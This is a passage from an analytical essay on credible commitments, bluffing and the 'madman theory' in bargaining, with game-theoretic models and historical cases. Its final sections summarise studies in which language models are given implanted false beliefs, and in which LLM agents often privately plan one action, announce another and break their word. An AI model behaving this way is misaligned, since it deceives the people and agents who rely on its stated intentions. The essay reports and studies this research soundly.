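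All of this assumes that the devices do what their code says and that everyone knows it, which removes the problem with commitment claims. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a real agent would have to show that the code it shares governs its behavior. Sharing code might also reveal the agent's private information before the other side has agreed to anything. They wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and ability to commit, and they presented the result as an ideal for cooperation without a trusted third party.

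### What proof must establish

Schelling's house buyer can show the seller the contract for his bet. The seller still needs to know that the bet covers this house, that it will remain in force until the sale, and that the third party will collect. The seller also needs to know that there is no second letter promising to return the buyer's money if he loses, but the buyer has no document that would show this.

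Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able, in effect, to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme assumption. For a commitment, the corresponding statement is "I have no way out." A driver who holds up a steering wheel has not proved this if there may be a spare one in the car.

Suppose *p* = 0.1, so ten of every 100 speakers are bound, and all ten have a genuine contract. If more than ten of the 90 free speakers have the same contract and a secret release from it, the listener should refuse even after reading the contract. So a proof can work while leaving some doubt, but it can't leave much when real commitments are rare.

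Doubt causes more trouble when speakers choose whether to bind themselves. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the first player's advantage from committing. This could happen in the demand game. Suppose binding oneself has a small cost and the listener's inspection is right 99 times in 100. A listener who is sure that all speakers bind themselves will dismiss a bad result as an error and yield anyway. Speakers can then avoid the cost by not binding themselves, so the listener can't stay sure that they all do.

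If circumstances bind a known share of speakers, a slightly unreliable inspection is still very useful. At *p* = 0.1, an inspection that passes every bound speaker and wrongly passes one free speaker in 100 raises the listener's belief that a speaker who passes is bound from 10% to 92%.

### When the listener must pay to check

Even when evidence exists, it may take time or money to examine. Suppose the listener thinks a claim is true with probability *b* and can find out for certain, but checking lowers its payoff by *k*. After checking, it yields to a bound speaker and refuses a free one, for an average payoff of 2 − *b* − *k*. This beats refusing outright if *b* is above *k*, and beats yielding without checking if *b* is below 1 − *k*. If *k* is 0.1, the listener should check whenever *b* is between 10% and 90%.

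When lying is penalized, fewer checks are needed to deter bluffing. Suppose *p* is 0.3, checking reduces the listener's payoff by 0.1, and a speaker caught in a lie loses 4 on top of having to back down. In equilibrium, the listener checks one claim in five and yields to the others. Of every 100 speakers, 70 are free, and only about three of those still bluff, so 90% of claims are true.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests language models on a richer version of this problem, a game called MixTalk. One model, the sender, knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and describes them to another model, the receiver, which has to estimate them all. Only half of the facts can be checked, and the receiver has a limited number of checks and takes a penalty for each one. The sender takes a penalty for each fact it states, and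 a larger one if a check exposes a lie. Five models from 2025 played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing.

The researchers also varied how much one receiver, GPT-5 mini, could verify when Grok 4.1 Fast was the sender. With no checks and no cost for making claims, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing things and left out unfavorable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with these automatic checks and least accurate with no checks.

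Receivers didn't always treat omissions as bad news. In the larger game, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini estimated omitted facts at close to their prior average, whereas Grossman's buyer would have assumed the worst. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because mentioning a fact costs the sender something in MixTalk, so a sender may omit one to avoid the cost rather than to hide bad news.

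GPT-4.1 mini spent far more on checking than any other receiver, yet its estimates were no better. Its average payoff was −0.09, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini disbelieved more true claims than any other model. Grok 4.1 Fast judged claims well but checked too many. Mahmud and colleagues then told it how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of fact. In the larger game, this cut its checking costs by about 19% and raised its average payoff by about 6%.

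## Claiming to be mad or out of control

A speaker who says "I can't restrain myself" is claiming to be committed by their own state of mind. The listener can't inspect a state of mind as they could a contract, so the claim alone leaves their estimate that it is true at the prior *p*. To raise that estimate, the speaker needs to behave in ways that sane speakers wouldn't.

In a March 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, as Kahn's driver does by throwing out the steering wheel. He can put up a forfeit, as the house buyer does with his bet. He can leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or he can appear irrational, which Ellsberg said Hitler did by actually being irrational.

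In another lecture that month, "The Political Uses of Madness", Ellsberg distinguished two kinds of madness that could help a blackmailer. McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory* explains that one is unpredictability, where the victim thinks the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is having unusual payoffs, where the blackmailer calculates correctly but doesn't mind war or will accept only total victory.

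In the demand game, a one percent chance that the speaker is mad can be enough to make the listener yield if conflict leaves each side with −98. A leader who threatens nuclear war therefore needs only a slight reputation for madness, much weaker than the one a union needs when it threatens a short strike.

Schelling also thought rationality could be a handicap in a conflict, and gave the example of mental patients who get their way by threatening to harm themselves. Neither he nor Ellsberg was advising presidents to try this, and Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant to warn Americans how their adversaries might behave.

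### Nixon and Vietnam

Richard Nixon coined the term "Madman Theory," according to a 1978 memoir by his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. His aides would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

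A man who calmly explains that he can't control himself seems to be in control. Having aides say it for him avoids this problem, but they work for him and want the same concession, so listeners have little more reason to believe them than to believe him.

Nixon also tried to seem mad through his actions. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) describes how he secretly ordered 18 nuclear-armed B-52 bombers to fly toward the Soviet Union in October 1969. He wanted Soviet leaders to think he might be mad enough to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The flight cost more than a verbal threat, but a sane president could also send bombers out and call them back.

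The two sides did not sign a peace agreement until January 1973. The historian Jeffrey Kimball, whom Acharya and Grillo quote, concluded that the madman theory has worked for some leaders but not for Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger in Vietnam. McManus cites Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who similarly found that Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats.

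### Why a threat needs a promise

The demand game assumes that a speaker who gets its way leaves the listener alone. If the speaker may be mad, the listener can't count on that. Let *t* be the chance that the speaker fights after a refusal, and *m* the chance that it fights even after the listener yields. Refusing is worth 2(1 − *t*) to the listener on average and yielding is worth 1 − *m*, so the listener should yield only if

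*t* > (1 + *m*)/2.

When *m* is zero, this is the usual threshold of 1/2. When *m* is 0.5, *t* must be above 0.75. If the speaker is equally likely to fight whether or not the listener yields, yielding never benefits the listener, however dangerous the speaker is.

The same holds when conflict gives each side a payoff of −98. A leader who has a 2% chance of starting a war if refused, and no chance otherwise, gets the concession, but one who has a 10% chance whatever the listener does gets nothing. The threat from Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer is therefore weaker if "anything" includes attacking people who have already given in.

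Schelling noted that the threat "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep them safe. A listener who expects more demands may prefer to fight now, before their opponent grows stronger. McManus describes a model she built with Andrew Kydd in which a state can attack even after getting what it demanded. A state that is less averse to war makes more believable threats, but may find it harder to win concessions peacefully, because its opponent fears that giving in will weaken it.

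### Four kinds of perceived madness

McManus uses two distinctions to predict when seeming mad will help a leader. The first is whether opponents think he calculates rationally but has extreme preferences, or sometimes acts without weighing the consequences. The second is whether they think his madness is limited to one issue or kind of provocation, or affects everything he does. She illustrates each combination with a historical case.

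| How opponents see the leader | Madness is limited | Madness is general |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Harmful (Saddam Hussein before the Iraq War) |
| Doesn't weigh consequences | Possibly helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) | Harmful (Qaddafi in the 1980s) |

Limited madness raises *t* while leaving *m* low. Extreme preferences work best because they can make *t* nearly certain, whereas a hot temper only makes a fight possible. Khrushchev's opponents thought he might start a war in anger if they defied him over Berlin, but were determined enough to take that risk.

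In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, called Hitler "half mad", but after meeting him reported no signs of insanity. British officials believed that Hitler cared intensely about uniting Germans in one state and hoped that his extreme demands would end there. Hitler publicly called the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, his last territorial demand in Europe. Britain and France let him take it, and six months later he occupied Prague. A leader's claim to be mad about only one issue is also cheap talk, because a leader who wants much more has a strong incentive to make the same claim.

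Saddam Hussein's case shows how much depends on what the listener believes. Officials in the Clinton administration thought he cared most about keeping his regime in power, so they believed they could contain him. Officials under George W. Bush thought he would always want more, so they had little doubt that he was dangerous, but no promise of restraint from him could reassure them. He readmitted weapons inspectors in late 2002, and the United States invaded anyway. American officials thought Muammar al-Qaddafi might lash out without provocation, and in 1986 the United States bombed targets in Libya, including the barracks where he lived.

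McManus acknowledges that these cases make the theory plausible but can't test it. Hitler and Khrushchev had powerful armed forces, while Saddam and Qaddafi were much weaker than the United States, and that difference alone might explain the different results. She replies that fear of Saddam becoming stronger was a reason to attack him, and that the United States would probably have tolerated more from Saddam and Qaddafi if it had thought them sane.

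### When sane leaders imitate mad ones

Acharya and Grillo modeled whether a sane leader can gain by pretending to be mad. In the simplest version of their model, country A either keeps the peace or attacks country B. If A attacks, B either surrenders or retaliates. If B retaliates, A either accepts an armistice or starts a total war.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
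| A attacks, B surrenders | 3 | 1 |
| A attacks, B retaliates, armistice | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| A attacks, B retaliates, total war | 0 | 0 |

A sane leader of A would choose the armistice over total war. So if B knows the leader is sane, B will retaliate, and A does better to keep the peace. A crazy leader always attacks and chooses total war.

Suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that A's leader is crazy. If sane leaders never attacked, B would assume any attacker was crazy and surrender, so sane leaders would want to attack. If sane leaders always attacked, B would learn nothing from an attack and would retaliate, so sane leaders would want to stop. In equilibrium, about one sane leader in ten attacks. Of every 100 leaders, one crazy leader and ten sane ones attack, which leaves B indifferent between surrendering and retaliating, and B retaliates ten times in eleven.

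War therefore breaks out in about 10% of encounters, although only 1% of A's leaders are crazy, and the attacker is sane in ten wars out of eleven. Sane leaders who pretend to be crazy gain nothing by it, because they get 3 one time in eleven and 1.9 otherwise, which averages 2, the same as they would have gotten from peace. B's average falls from 3 to 2.78.

In this model, a sane leader of A benefits from pretending to be crazy only if B already thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that A's leader is crazy. Every sane leader then attacks, and B always surrenders. In Acharya and Grillo's fuller model, either side may be crazy, and a sane leader stops pretending if the opponent is too likely to be crazy as well.

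The leaders in this model imitate madness by attacking, because B would ignore a mere claim to be mad. The model also leaves out the problem of restraint by assuming that even a crazy attacker stops once it gets what it wants. This makes the madman strategy work better than it would if the victim had to worry about further demands.

### Reputations for madness in real disputes

McManus (2021), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, used news reports to measure how often people described leaders as mad. Such reputations are rare. In a Good Authority article about Vladimir Putin's sudden reputation for madness, she wrote that the press had accused fewer than 8% of leaders in office from 1986 to 2010 of insanity, even casually, and had regularly called fewer than 2% madmen.

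McManus asks two questions. The first is whether a leader's reputation discourages other countries from starting military disputes (general deterrence). These disputes include threats and displays of force as well as attacks. She analyzed about 62,000 observations of pairs of countries and controlled for factors including military power, distance, democracy and recent disputes.

Leaders with a reputation for madness were more likely to be targets. Other countries were 1.4 times as likely to start a dispute with a leader who had a slight reputation for madness as with one who had none. The estimate for strong reputations implies that a pair of countries with a 0.7% chance of a dispute, the average in the data, would have about a 6% chance if the potential target's leader seemed very mad. Leaders whom the press calls mad may also do other things that provoke attacks, but the result held when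 McManus compared similar countries and when she used only news sources from outside the United States.

Once a dispute began, targets responded with a threat or force of their own in 42% of 759 cases. McManus's estimates imply that a strong reputation for madness on the initiator's side would raise that chance to about 59%. A slight reputation made no clear difference overall, but it reduced resistance when the initiator had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities. The study originally linked this benefit to military strength, but the finding changed after McManus corrected an error in her data.

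She thinks restraint explains the pattern. A weak country with a slightly odd leader can frighten an opponent without making it fear for its future, but a strong country with a very mad leader can't credibly promise to stop.

The findings about crises are less secure than those about deterrence. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes had an initiator with a strong reputation for madness, and the effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years, while the effect on deterrence remained. An earlier analysis, *Trump’s foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a “Madman” advantage* (McManus, Gerard and colleagues, 2017), even found that targets resisted very mad initiators less often than sane ones (43% versus 57% of the time). It used fewer years of news reports and counted more leaders as very mad. Those leaders were still about two-thirds less likely to win the dispute.

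### Costs at home

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) supports the madman theory more than most earlier research does. Schwartz ran five survey experiments that varied how mad a leader seemed in an otherwise identical scenario. This design separates a leader's reputation from the behavior that earned it, which is hard to do with historical data. Perceived madness brought limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also brought significant disadvantages at home that could cancel them out.

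In principle, a leader's display of madness could be more convincing if seeming mad would lose him votes. A sane leader would then have a reason not to pretend, while one who truly ignores consequences would not be deterred. But domestic opponents can also restrain a leader or remove him from office, and foreign governments that see this happening will doubt the claim that nobody can hold him back.

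### Why the act is hard to keep up

A leader who rages only when it is useful, and calms down as soon as he gets his way, seems to be using rage as a tool. To be convincing, he would also need some outbursts that gain him nothing or even hurt him. But the outbursts that make his threat credible also suggest that he is mad in general, which makes his promise to stop after a concession less believable.

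Displays of temper do sometimes work. McManus cites psychological experiments in which negotiators won concessions by showing anger or switching unpredictably between emotions. She also cites Seanon Wong's research on the Berlin crisis, which found that anger can influence bargaining when it comes from leaders who are usually calm. Such leaders can more easily convince others that the anger will pass, so this finding supports losing one's temper rarely rather than building a reputation as a madman.

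A leader who says he is being unpredictable on purpose undermines the strategy further, because he admits that he is free to act otherwise. Nixon meant to keep his reasoning private, but Donald Trump said in 2016 that the United States needed to be unpredictable, and in 2019 he took credit for bringing North Korea to the negotiating table with an approach that others had called crazy. McManus thought Trump's volatility could help against countries such as Iran and North Korea, but advised him to stop endorsing the theory in public and to show that he would cooperate with countries that made concessions. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the second Trump administration's tariffs a "negotiating strategy". A foreign government that hears this has good reason to hold out and see whether the tariffs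 last.

Trump's supporters argue that the uncertainty itself deters. *The Smartest People in the Chat* (Brock, 2026), a critical essay, quotes the investor Bill Ackman as saying in 2024 that if Trump threatened to bomb Moscow over Ukraine, Putin "wouldn't know whether he was serious or not". This is Ellsberg's argument about a 1% chance. Trump needn't be mad for it to work, but Putin must think that Moscow would be safe if he complied.

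Latham (2026) described tariffs and threats of force that appeared and then vanished, and wrote that the White House seemed to regard erratic behavior as an asset. During the 2026 war with Iran, some supporters said the madman theory would make Tehran back down. Henderson (2026), in the partisan commentary *Trump's 'madman theory' backfires*, argued that it had done the opposite.

*It's a Mad World* (Zeitzoff 2026) recounts how Trump belittled Canada, called for annexing it, and made demands on subjects from trucking to the status of the French language. In August, Canada walked out of trade talks and announced retaliatory tariffs, despite the likely economic cost. Zeitzoff is open to the idea that irrationality can help a bargainer, and he and Andrew Little had earlier published a model in which evolution may favor "irrationally tough" bargainers. Canada might have refused such large demands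 from anyone, but the talk of annexation also gave it little reason to think that one concession would be the last.

Observers may not be able to tell whether there is a strategy. In *Madmen and Realists*, a review of books on the madman theory and foreign policy, Freedman (2026) complained that analysts waste effort explaining moves that Trump doesn't understand himself. A foreign government that agrees with Freedman will take Trump's threats more seriously than one that thinks he is acting, but will also put less trust in any deal he offers.

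## Coming to believe one's own claim

A speaker who pretends to be bound may come to mean it. A house buyer who has insisted all week that $16,000 is his limit might come to believe that his bank would refuse to lend him more, or grow so attached to the figure that he would rather lose the house than pay $17,000. No contract or instruction ties him, and his claim was false when he first made it. But he will now walk away from a higher price, so the seller has to treat him as bound.

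The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, an idea he developed with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Conscious liars may give themselves away, for example by seeming nervous, while people who believe what they say have nothing to hide. They also avoid the mental effort of lying, and may be punished less if the falsehood is discovered. Even people who dislike lying will readily repeat a false claim they believe.

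Pinker (2011), in *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, accepted that self-deception can work when an audience is trying to detect lies, but thought people applied the theory too widely. In his view, self-deception requires the mind to hold an accurate picture of the facts as well as the false one, and someone who only needs motivation would do better to change their rule for when to act than to misjudge the facts. The buyer who believes his bank won't lend more than $16,000 will also pass up a better house at $18,000, whereas one who is merely stubborn about the first house won't.

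### Experiments on self-persuasion

Other commentators pointed out that most of von Hippel and Trivers's evidence concerned processes within one person, because few experiments had studied self-deception between people. *Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports two such experiments, with 688 subjects in total. After an intelligence test, half of the subjects learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, all subjects privately stated how likely they thought they were to be among the top two in their group. They were paid for accuracy, so exaggerating would have cost them money.

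In a 2016 draft, Schwardmann and van der Weele reported that subjects who expected to persuade someone were 50 percent more overconfident than the others and responded less to objective feedback. The feedback was partly random, so it made some people more confident than others by chance, and those people were then more persuasive. According to their later summary, *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), confidence helped through both what people said and how they behaved.

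Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same two effects. They also found that when participants could look for information about their own performance, those with a reason to persuade others searched in a way that tended to produce good news, which is one way people bring about the first effect.

Debating competitions provide a test outside the laboratory, because organizers randomly assign debaters to sides shortly before the debate. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found that experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs toward the side they had to argue and became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of debate with the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Two negotiators who have each persuaded themselves of a position may therefore disagree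 as much after a meeting as they did before it.

These people became too optimistic about their test scores or their side of a debate, where the truth was uncertain enough to allow wishful thinking. None of them came to believe that they could not give way. A union official could probably come to believe, in the same way, that the members would reject anything below $2, since nobody knows exactly what they would accept. The house buyer would find it much harder to convince himself that he had placed a bet with a third party when he hadn't.

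### Emotions that others can see

Speakers can also change what they want. The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions bind people to actions they would reject if they calculated. Frank (1987) used the example of blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. A blush is embarrassing when it exposes a lie, but a person known to blush can win trust that others can't. His 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* extended the argument to other emotions. According to the summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even at a loss to themselves.

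In the demand game, a calm free speaker backs down after a refusal and gets 2. If a refusal makes the speaker angry enough to prefer fighting, it will fight, even though it then gets 0. A temper therefore helps the speaker only if the listener notices it beforehand and yields.

Let *q* be the chance that the listener perceives the change, and suppose the listener yields only after perceiving it. As with any real commitment, the speaker gains from the change only if 3*q* is more than the 2 that a free speaker gets, so *q* must be above 2/3. If conflict leaves each side with −8, *q* must be above 10/11. A worse conflict makes the listener more willing to yield on slight evidence, but it also harms the speaker far more if the listener misses the commitment.

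Good actors also raise the minimum *q*. If the listener mistakes a fraction *w* of free speakers for bound ones, staying free is worth 2 + *w*, so *q* has to exceed (2 + *w*)/3. Suppose ten speakers in 100 have a real temper, and listeners see signs of it in eight of them and in 5% of the other 90. Of the speakers who show the signs, 64% have a real temper, so listeners yield to them. Speakers with a temper average 2.4, compared with 2.05 for the rest. If 20% of calm speakers can fake the signs, the 64% falls to 31%. Listeners then refuse everyone, and having a temper is worth 0.

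Signs of temper are also unconvincing when real tempers are rare. Even if listeners mistake only 5% of calm speakers for hot-tempered ones, the signs are too unreliable to act on when fewer than about six speakers in 100 have a real temper. A lone hothead in a calm population is refused and gains nothing by fighting, however visible the rage, because the listener reasonably takes it for an act.

### Which preferences survive

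Economists have asked whether evolution would favor people who want something other than what benefits them. In their models, people act on their preferences, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that when others can see a player's preferences, almost every kind of distortion in those preferences can benefit the player in almost every game of a broad class, though the distortion may have to be in a particular direction. For example, slight spite may help where slight altruism would hurt.

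One of their examples can represent two firms choosing how much to produce. With made-up numbers, each firm earns q × (12 − q − r/2), where q is its own output and r is its rival's. Two unbiased firms each produce 4.8 and earn 23.04. Suppose one firm overestimates its return on each unit by 0.1, and its rival knows this. The biased firm produces about 4.85, the rival cuts back slightly, and the biased firm earns 23.07. If the rival doesn't notice the bias and stays at 4.8, the biased firm loses only 0.0025. A small mistake near the best output barely reduces the firm's earnings, and the rival's reaction is worth about 12 times as much as that loss.

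This is why the theorem is so general, and also why it doesn't apply to the demand game. Heifetz and colleagues restrict it to games where players can adjust their actions by small amounts, and say that games with a fixed list of actions need a separate analysis. A speaker in the demand game can only fight or back down, so if it becomes just angry enough to fight and nobody notices, it loses the full 2.

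The theorem also assumes that players can see each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues showed in the example above that biases can survive when players see them with some error, but they could not prove this for games in general. They also concluded that a player can usually gain by delegating to a representative with different preferences. But the opponent has to know what the representative wants, and a buyer can misrepresent an agent's temper as easily as his own limit.

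In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya varied how likely players are to see each other's preferences. When players can't see them, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs, so distorted preferences give no advantage. When players can always see them, a stable outcome has to be efficient. Even a small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences can destabilize some outcomes that would otherwise be stable.

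The stag hunt helps explain that last result. In a population that always hunts rabbits, everyone gets 7. A few newcomers also hunt rabbits unless they recognize each other, in which case they hunt stag and get 9 each. They lose nothing when recognition fails, so even rare recognition helps them spread. But a speaker that has become bound gets 0 whenever the listener fails to recognize it.

The quality of the evidence matters as well as how often it appears. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) showed that if each signal of the opponent's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable no matter how often players receive these signals. A hunter should switch to stag only when more than 7/8 sure that their partner will do the same, and a faint hint won't make them that sure. Similarly, a slight edge in a speaker's voice leaves a skeptical listener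 close to *p*, even if every bound speaker has it.

### What happens after a refusal

Even a listener who can tell that a speaker sincerely believes it is bound needs to know whether that belief will outlast a refusal. Take 100 speakers, of whom ten are bound and say so, ten falsely claim to be bound, and 80 admit that they are not. Half of the claims are true. Now suppose ten of the 80 talk themselves into believing that they are bound, and claim to be. If those ten would back down when refused, only a third of the 30 claimants would fight, and the listener should refuse. If they would fight, two-thirds of the claimants would, and the listener should yield.

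A false belief in a binding device is especially likely to collapse once the listener refuses, because the speaker then gets 2 instead of 0 by finding a way out. The driver who thinks he threw out the steering wheel will check under the seat, unless he has only two seconds left. A seller can also prompt a buyer to check by asking him to call his bank. The speaker would profit most from a belief that lasted until the refusal and then collapsed, since he would get 3 with a trusting listener and still get 2 with a skeptical one. These are the same payoffs a liar gets, so a listener who expects this kind of belief should give sincerity no weight.

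Changed preferences hold up better than mistaken beliefs because they don't rest on an error that the speaker can discover. A furious seller may think revenge is worth losing the sale, and still think so after careful reflection. But her anger may fade, and a listener who suspects this can suggest meeting again next week, whereas waiting would not change a legal prohibition.

A speaker might instead rely on a resolution, deciding in advance not to back down even though it knows that it can and would prefer to. In 1986, the philosopher David Gauthier defended such a policy, called constrained maximization. People who follow it keep their agreements with others who do the same, even when breaking one would benefit them more, so they can make agreements that people who don't follow it can't. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as strategic signals*, argued that Frank's theory depends on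 a version of this idea, which they think critics have decisively refuted.

In the demand game, a speaker who reconsiders its resolution after a refusal will back down like any other free speaker. Gauthier's supporters can answer that a speaker who reconsiders never had a firm resolution, and that a visibly firm one would have won 3. This explains why a speaker would want to be resolute, but not why it should accept 0 once the threat has failed. Pride or a dislike of breaking one's word might give it a reason, but that reason would come from the speaker's preferences rather than its resolution. Such motives sometimes seem strong enough, since defenders in Tingley and Walter's experiment fought more after making threats. However, only one of the five Stockholm sellers whose threats failed carried out the threat.

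### False beliefs in language models

Researchers can implant a false belief in a language model and then try to argue the model out of it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of implanting such beliefs, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They stated the falsehood in the model's instructions, edited the parts of the model associated with a fact, or trained the model on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the falsehood as true. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

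Models that had only read the falsehood in their instructions used it in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, but often dropped it when challenged. Beliefs from the invented documents were much more durable. They mostly survived when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked for its real opinion, and when a second model argued against them for four turns. In a separate test on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, more thinking time made almost no difference. Models seldom reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning.

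Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A purchasing agent's spending ceiling contradicts nothing a model would have learned elsewhere, so by this standard a belief in it should be fairly easy to implant. But Slocum and colleagues tested beliefs about the world, and none of their models stood to gain by discovering the truth, whereas a speaker who has been refused does.

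A negotiator's limits change with each deal, so training a model on thousands of documents for every new belief would be slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model based on Qwen3-8B to believe whatever appears in a special field of its instructions. On simple questions about false claims it had not seen in training, the model treated the claim as its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% before training. These beliefs gave way more easily than separately trained ones when a user replied that reliable sources disagreed.

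Further training to stop the model from citing its instructions raised its scores, but Sutradhar and Roger caution that it may only have learned not to mention where the fact came from. They don't claim that the model believed what it read about its own situation, because going along with what it was told could equally explain its behavior. A statement that the model cannot exceed a certain price is a claim about its own situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same doubt about beliefs from invented documents, since a model may be playing a role or may hold a belief in one context and not in another. In all of this work people altered the models, so it doesn't show how well a belief would last if an agent had implanted it in itself and could remember why.

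## How language-model agents keep and believe announcements

Agents built on language models often tell each other what they are going to do. To test whether the agents keep their word, researchers have had them play games much like those that economists gave to students. Almost all of this work concerns announced intentions, such as "I will order the cheap dish", rather than claims that the agent is already bound to an action.

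### Announcements written by the researchers

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each model read the rules, a line stating what it had publicly announced, and a summary of what the others had announced. It then privately chose its real action. The instructions told it to maximize its own payout, and breaking an announcement carried no penalty. On average, models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

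The researchers assigned these announcements in every possible combination, rather than letting the models write them, so that each model faced the same temptations. This isolates the decision to depart from a stated action, but it does not test whether the model would ever have made that statement.

In the public goods game, each player can put zero to five tokens into a shared pool, and always earns most by putting in none. A player who ignored its assigned announcement and always contributed nothing would break it five times in six, or 83% of the time. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke theirs at the same rate. In the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill and each person does best by ordering the expensive dish. A player who ignored its announcement there would break it 50% of the time, and both models did so 50% of the time. In both games, the announcement seems to have had no effect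 on the models' choices.

The models' explanations fit this reading. GPT-5.1 graded 20,428 explanations of broken announcements on a scale from not mentioning the announcement to reasoning strategically about breaking it. For most models, most explanations fell toward the no-mention end. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model has little reason to discuss an announcement that someone else wrote for it.

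In the weakest-link game, some models relied on other players' announcements while breaking their own. Each player chooses an effort from zero to five and scores three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own. A player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash broke their own announcements in 83% of scenarios, nearly always in a way that would raise their score if everyone else kept their word.

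Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks assigned promises would probably break its own too. Vanberg's experiment with switched dictators gives some reason to doubt this, because people kept their own promises much more often than promises someone else had made.

### Private plans and public announcements

*When Agents Lie*, by an overlapping team, let the models write their own announcements. Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play ten rounds of one of the same six games, with 20 groups in each condition. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action in turn, and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups where every agent used the same model.

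| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol (a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons (a lake that can be overfished) | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Averaged over the table, agents broke just under half of their announcements. In about four-fifths of these cases, the agent had already privately planned a different action when it made the announcement. That share was above 90% in the conditions with the most deviation, such as the diner's dilemma for GPT-5.2 and Llama. It was only 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where the model usually planned to keep its announcement but chose a different action after hearing the others.

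These plans are weaker evidence of intent than they seem. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested to the agent that the two could differ. A written plan is also model output, and may not reflect the process that produces the action.

No model was honest or dishonest throughout, and the differences between games partly follow the theory of self-committing and self-signaling announcements. In the weakest-link game, an agent that expects high effort from the others does best by matching it, and an agent that plans to make no effort gains nothing by misleading them. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in this game. In the diner's dilemma, each diner benefits when the others order cheaply, whatever that diner plans to order. GPT-5.2 kept only about 3% of its announcements in this game, which resembles the prisoner's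 dilemma in which Charness's senders rarely kept their promises.

Models broke a smaller share of their announcements in the weakest-link game when they chose the wording themselves, but a larger share in the diner's dilemma. In the weakest-link game, GPT-5 broke 83% of the announcements it was assigned, while GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its own. In the diner's dilemma, the rate rose from 50% to 97%, presumably because half of the assigned announcements were "expensive", which a selfish player would keep anyway. The model version and the number of rounds also changed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

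An agent that breaks its announcement isn't always trying to exploit the others. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so their average payoff was 2.99, just under the 3 that each diner gets when everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 agents all ordered the expensive dish and got 2 each.

The rate of broken announcements doesn't measure how much a listener can learn from them. An agent that always says "cheap" and always orders the expensive dish breaks its word every time, but a listener who knows this habit could predict the order just as well without the announcement. Likewise, when every speaker claims to be bound, a listener learns nothing from the claim.

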